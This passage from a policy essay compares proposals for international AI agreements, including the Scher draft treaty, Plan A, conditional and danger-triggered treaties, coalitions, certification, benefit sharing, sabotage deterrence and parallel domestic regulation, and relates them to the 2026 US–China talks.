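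Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they outline a gradual approach. The American and Chinese leaders would begin by ruling out certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They would then open secure channels, make confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential systems, and warn each other of very large training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after taking these steps.

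Under Plan A, the two governments would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, finding the existing ones, and moving nearly all of them into data centres that both sides could audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan. Companies would keep developing AI under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same pace. Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, says Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

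| | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | As soon as the political will exists | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, restart in 2040 |
| Limit | A fixed cap on the computing power used in training | A rising ceiling on capability, then a pause at the level of top human experts |
| Research | A ban on work that advances towards superintelligence | Publication of frontier research |
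| Other countries | Membership, with a seat on the council for some | Shared benefits in return for following the rules, with little real vote |
| A member that leaves | Must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters | Loses the data centres built since the deal |

The AI Futures Project thinks China would accept Plan A because China is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing, and because Chinese leaders also worry about losing control of AI. The draft treaty similarly offers China an equal seat on the council and an end to the American lead.

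These terms make the United States the harder country to persuade. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, which the Trump administration wants to keep. Plan A assumes an unusually wise American president who acts after several alarming incidents. It puts the chance of something like its plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if that did happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

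Plan A explains in detail how the United States and China would monitor each other, but not how they would settle disputes. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, discusses the plan's own example, in which a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for models to learn on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe and American regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at each other and bargain until both countries ban it. The essay argues that governments sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that bargaining case by case would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either government would make its economy so vulnerable to the other without knowing how they would settle disputes.

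Under the draft treaty, a member accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But a surprise inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so as long as China and the United States were its only members, each could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would then have to rely on their own intelligence gathering, which the treaty also allows.

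Plan A has a harsher remedy for cheating. Each country could destroy the other's newer data centres because they would either have built-in kill switches or stand in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The aim is to return both sides to where they stood before the deal. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed sites would tempt each side to strike first, especially during a false alarm. A country whose economy depended less on AI might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

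The pause might also be too long for states to keep to it. In Gan's example, a monitored pause remains better than racing for only about 19 months, but Plan A's pause lasts five years. However, Gan assumes that a cheating state continues developing AI at full speed. In Plan A, that state would have only the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors failed to find, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to become decisive. But Koopmanschap and Barten thought investigators might fail to trace about 5 per cent of the world's frontier chips, which would support a larger secret project.

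### Commitments that wait for a condition

A government that fears being the only one to restrain itself could ask for a minimum participation clause that names its rivals, so that the treaty binds nobody until they have ratified it. Dario Amodei's position is similar, since he would support a verifiable freeze that includes China.

Signing early carries little risk if the treaty takes effect only when both states have signed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. Under such a treaty, a state that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and 2 if it doesn't, while a state that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, provided that neither state can cheat once the treaty is in force. A government would also find it harder to blame its rival for its own refusal to sign.

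But a rule that names China and the United States gives each of them a veto, as the Kyoto Protocol's clause gave Russia a strong bargaining position. A government could also sign for show if it was confident its rival would refuse. Nobody would be under any restraint until the treaty took effect, and the limit in the text could be out of date by then. Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting a technical body revise the limit before the treaty took effect, and by making domestic testing rules binding from the start.

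The Conditional AI Safety Treaty works differently, despite its name, because its condition is the level of danger from AI. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for signatories, including at least the United States and China, to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a more detailed version, in which AI safety institutes would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, at intervals during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the project.

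A government that doubts the danger should expect to give up little by joining this treaty, because it thinks the pause will never happen. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* adds that many leading AI companies have already adopted similar policies.

The treaty depends on tests that everyone accepts, and those don't exist yet. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote Britain's institute saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. China is also outside the network of institutes that would apply the treaty's tests. An institute might have to stop its own country's best model on disputed evidence while a rival was a few months behind, and its government would then be under great pressure to overrule it.

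### Starting with a smaller group

Countries that already trust each other could start without China. Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies (an "entente") secure a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to other countries that supported its strategy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Amodei hoped they would eventually give up competing with the democracies in order to receive the same benefits.

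The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked this idea the same month in an essay called *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that companies are closer to building AI that surpasses humans than to knowing how to control it, so a race to build it would be a suicide race that everyone loses if anyone finishes. He proposed that each country set safety standards for its own industry out of self-interest, and that China and the United States then press the rest of the world to do the same.

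Tegmark's criticism is strongest if nobody can learn to control such systems in time. If a lead of several months were enough to make a system safe, the democracies might do better by staying ahead. But the entente strategy needs a lasting lead, and in 2026 Chinese companies were still only months behind despite years of export controls. China can also recruit members, as it has for its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so an entente might create two rival blocs instead of isolating China.

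Allies also learned from the American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 that access can end suddenly. Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the restrictions caused a panic among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. An offer of American AI in return for loyalty is worth less to a country that has seen Washington withdraw access.

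This worry helps explain the interest in a coalition of middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but no frontier companies. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that members restrict dangerous research at home, check each other's compliance, and use trade restrictions to push outsiders, including both superpowers, to join. The coalition would have leverage if it included the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

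But most of these countries depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch government already withholds the most advanced chipmaking machines from China at Washington's urging, but it could expect severe retaliation if it refused to supply machines for making American chips. The coalition could therefore press China much more easily than America, and Beijing would see it as another part of the entente. Middle powers would be more likely to succeed if they asked both the United States and China for something modest, such as sharing test results or reporting incidents.

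Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to try this kind of persuasion. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham's government would seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

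The G20 is a good forum for wide participation because its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. But it works by consensus, so the least willing member can weaken any text. In September 2026 its members agreed on voluntary objectives in the *AI Prosperity Compact*, which promotes industrial growth and training for workers. A year earlier, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a global compact on AI at a G20 summit that Donald Trump boycotted. Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* contrasts his call with the American rejection of central control by international bodies. The Manchester Compact will probably be a declaration too, but it could be useful if it included a common form for reporting incidents.

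### Certified standards for markets and chips

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 to tie trade to safety standards. An International AI Organization would certify whole countries, checking that each government enforced agreed rules on its own companies. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, and it could also refuse to sell them chips. Within each country, companies would need a licence to train large models, and cloud providers would turn away customers without one.

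Certification appeals to governments that dislike foreign inspectors in their laboratories, because the certifying organisation would mostly examine their regulators. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and shared benefits are the most promising incentives for joining any AI agreement. A small country would find it very hard to stay out if both the United States and China required certificates.

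The two leading AI countries would be harder to persuade. China has a huge home market and makes its own AI chips, though less advanced ones, so it could survive without a certificate, though it would be worse off. A ban on Chinese AI products would also hurt the member states. They might have to trace which imported goods had been designed with the help of a Chinese model, much like working out each product's carbon emissions. Trager and colleagues also limited their proposal to civilian AI, so a certified country could still be racing to develop AI in its military laboratories.

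Washington could apply the same idea to chips alone by licensing exports only to foreign data centres that accept audits. This is easier to enforce because the buyer needs a physical product. If Washington instead traded chips for a promise, China could break the promise after delivery. With audits, the supplier could stop further sales and spare parts if the auditors found a violation, though it could not retrieve the chips already delivered.

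### Giving followers a share

A leading state can also make racing less attractive by giving its rival some of what it hopes to win. In *The IAEA Solution*, Trager and a co-author use game theory to study when a leader should share knowledge with a laggard in exchange for restraint. They base this exchange on the nuclear bargain that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees, in which states accept restraint in return for civilian technology.

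A simple example shows why such a deal can benefit both sides. Suppose victory is worth 10 and defeat nothing, and the follower has a 20 per cent chance of winning. A race also carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that costs each side 10. Their expected payoffs from racing are

leader: 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 10 = 5.3

follower: 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.2.

If the follower stays out of the race and the leader can then develop the technology safely, the leader could give the follower benefits worth 3 and keep 7, leaving both better off than if they raced. Without the danger, racing would be worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the follower. That already adds up to the whole prize of 10, so there would be nothing to gain from a deal.

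Shared knowledge can help the follower race. If it raised the follower's chance of winning to 60 per cent, racing would be worth 0.85 × 6 − 1.5, or 3.6, and the follower would do better to break the deal. A leader should therefore prefer to share the products of AI, such as medicines or the use of a finished model, rather than methods for building it. But the leader can switch off access to a model, as the United States did in June, so a follower may insist on something it can keep.

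Some proposals would solve this with a joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe several in which only an international institution could develop models above a certain size, and the members would share the results. Plan A would instead let companies in many countries catch up by requiring all of them to publish their frontier research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that publication could spread a method so efficient that anyone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. In that case, no agreement about data centres would help. Plan A is meant to slow the search for better algorithms, but it would not ban researchers from sharing them.

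### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals might restrain each other without any treaty. If one country seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would disrupt its AI project. They could start with spying, then covertly spoil training runs, attack power or cooling systems with malware, and finally bomb data centres. Expecting this, no country would try to dominate the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. They suggest making it more stable by stating clearly which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection.

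The idea doesn't require any state to join, which is an advantage over a treaty. A state that is behind in AI, such as China, also has reason to welcome it, because that state could stop the leading one without catching up.

The main weakness is that nobody knows when to attack. No instrument can show that an AI project is about to become decisive, as radar can show that missiles are in the air, and experts would disagree about the signs. A country that attacked too early could start a war over an ordinary training run, but if it waited too long the attack would achieve nothing. A country could also protect its project by hiding it or spreading it over many sites. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls the result an uneasy balance that could escalate into a hot war.

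Sabotage looks more plausible as a way to enforce a treaty, because the treaty could at least define what is forbidden. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. In their draft treaty, they ask members not to treat such an attack as provocative if it is necessary and proportionate. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either accepting the bombing of its own data centre because the attack was proportionate under a treaty. The threat is more credible against smaller countries than between these two, which matter most.

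### Acting at home and comparing notes

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each government would reduce the risks from its own companies' AI because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would meet to exchange warnings about new dangers and ways to test for them, and to learn how seriously the other takes a given risk.

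Sheehan thinks the United States and China could learn from each other. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, while China has a system for registering and testing models that has not dramatically slowed its companies. Some tests could help a rival build the ability they detect, so he suggests weighing how much each exchange would improve safety against how much it would improve capabilities. A method that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

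The exchanges do not require trust. American officials couldn't simply take a Chinese colleague's word that Beijing was testing for some danger, but after several hours of technical questions they would probably know whether the Chinese side had thought hard about it. Sheehan would not trade chips for more Chinese safety work, because he doubts that a half-hearted concession would make AI safer.

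China and the United States can start taking parallel action immediately, and neither loses much if the other stops taking part. However, parallel action does little to reduce the fear of falling behind. It can correct an exaggerated belief that the rival is being reckless, but a government that learns its rival is close behind may become less willing to slow down. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

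Kokotajlo now favours a more ambitious version, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. One possible rule would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and development. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Gan's example gives this some support, since the American lead shrinks but does not disappear if American companies move at half their old pace. But if China depends less on American work than Gan assumes, it could use the slowdown to overtake the United States.

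### How the designs compare

| Design | Who must join at the start | What outsiders lose | How much checking it needs | If China or the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between the leaders | Both | AI chips, and perhaps secret projects to sabotage | Very much | It cannot start |
| Treaty that waits for named rivals | Nobody to sign, both to take effect | Nothing until it takes effect | None before then, much afterwards | It stays dormant |
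| Treaty triggered by danger | Both | Little | Shared tests, and proof of any pause | It binds only the side that signed |
| Coalition of democracies | The United States and its main allies | Advanced chips and the coalition's AI | Mostly enforcement of export controls | Without China, the race continues; without America, there is no lead to use |
| Coalition of middle powers | Several countries that supply chips or large markets | Trade with the members | Moderate | It keeps pressing, at the risk of retaliation |
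| Certified standards | Several large markets | Sales, and possibly chips | Audits of national regulators | It still influences smaller countries |
| Sharing with followers | The leader and at least one follower | Shared technology and income | Enough to show that followers aren't racing | It fails without the leader, and does little without the main follower |
| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | Nobody is outside it | Constant spying | It needs no consent, but could lead to war |
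| Parallel action at home | Nobody | Contact with the other side's experts | Very little | The other can still act alone |

Several of these designs would work better together. A clause that delays a deal from taking effect until both leading countries have joined would make it safer for each to sign. Certificates could then bring in other countries, since few could withstand losing both markets. Parallel action is compatible with almost all the other designs, and it could produce the common tests that a treaty triggered by danger would need.

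Other proposals would undermine each other if combined. The United States can't offer China an enforced tie while leading a coalition whose purpose is to stay ahead of it. Sharing technology with a follower conflicts with keeping chips from it, unless auditors can watch how it uses the chips. The Netherlands and Japan would have to choose between supporting the American lead and pressing both leaders equally. A treaty that banned research towards superintelligence could not adopt Plan A's rule that companies must publish such research.

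The American–Chinese talks of 2026 most resemble Sheehan's parallel action. Each government still sets its own rules, and the two have agreed to talk about risks and report incidents without limiting what either may build. The talks also overlap with the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe. The incident channel is one of the secure channels in those stages, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, if China confirms it, would rule out one use of AI. But neither government has announced that it will disclose its most powerful systems or warn the other of large training runs, which would come next in Scher and colleagues' stages.

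The talks go against Sheehan's advice by putting AI inside a trade negotiation, where either side can ask for a concession on chips. American policy outside the talks is closer to the entente, since Washington has tightened its chip rules and Bessent hopes to spread American safety practices abroad. Beijing therefore has some reason to suspect that Washington wants to use the dialogue to protect its lead, though nothing the two have agreed so far would require China to accept second place.
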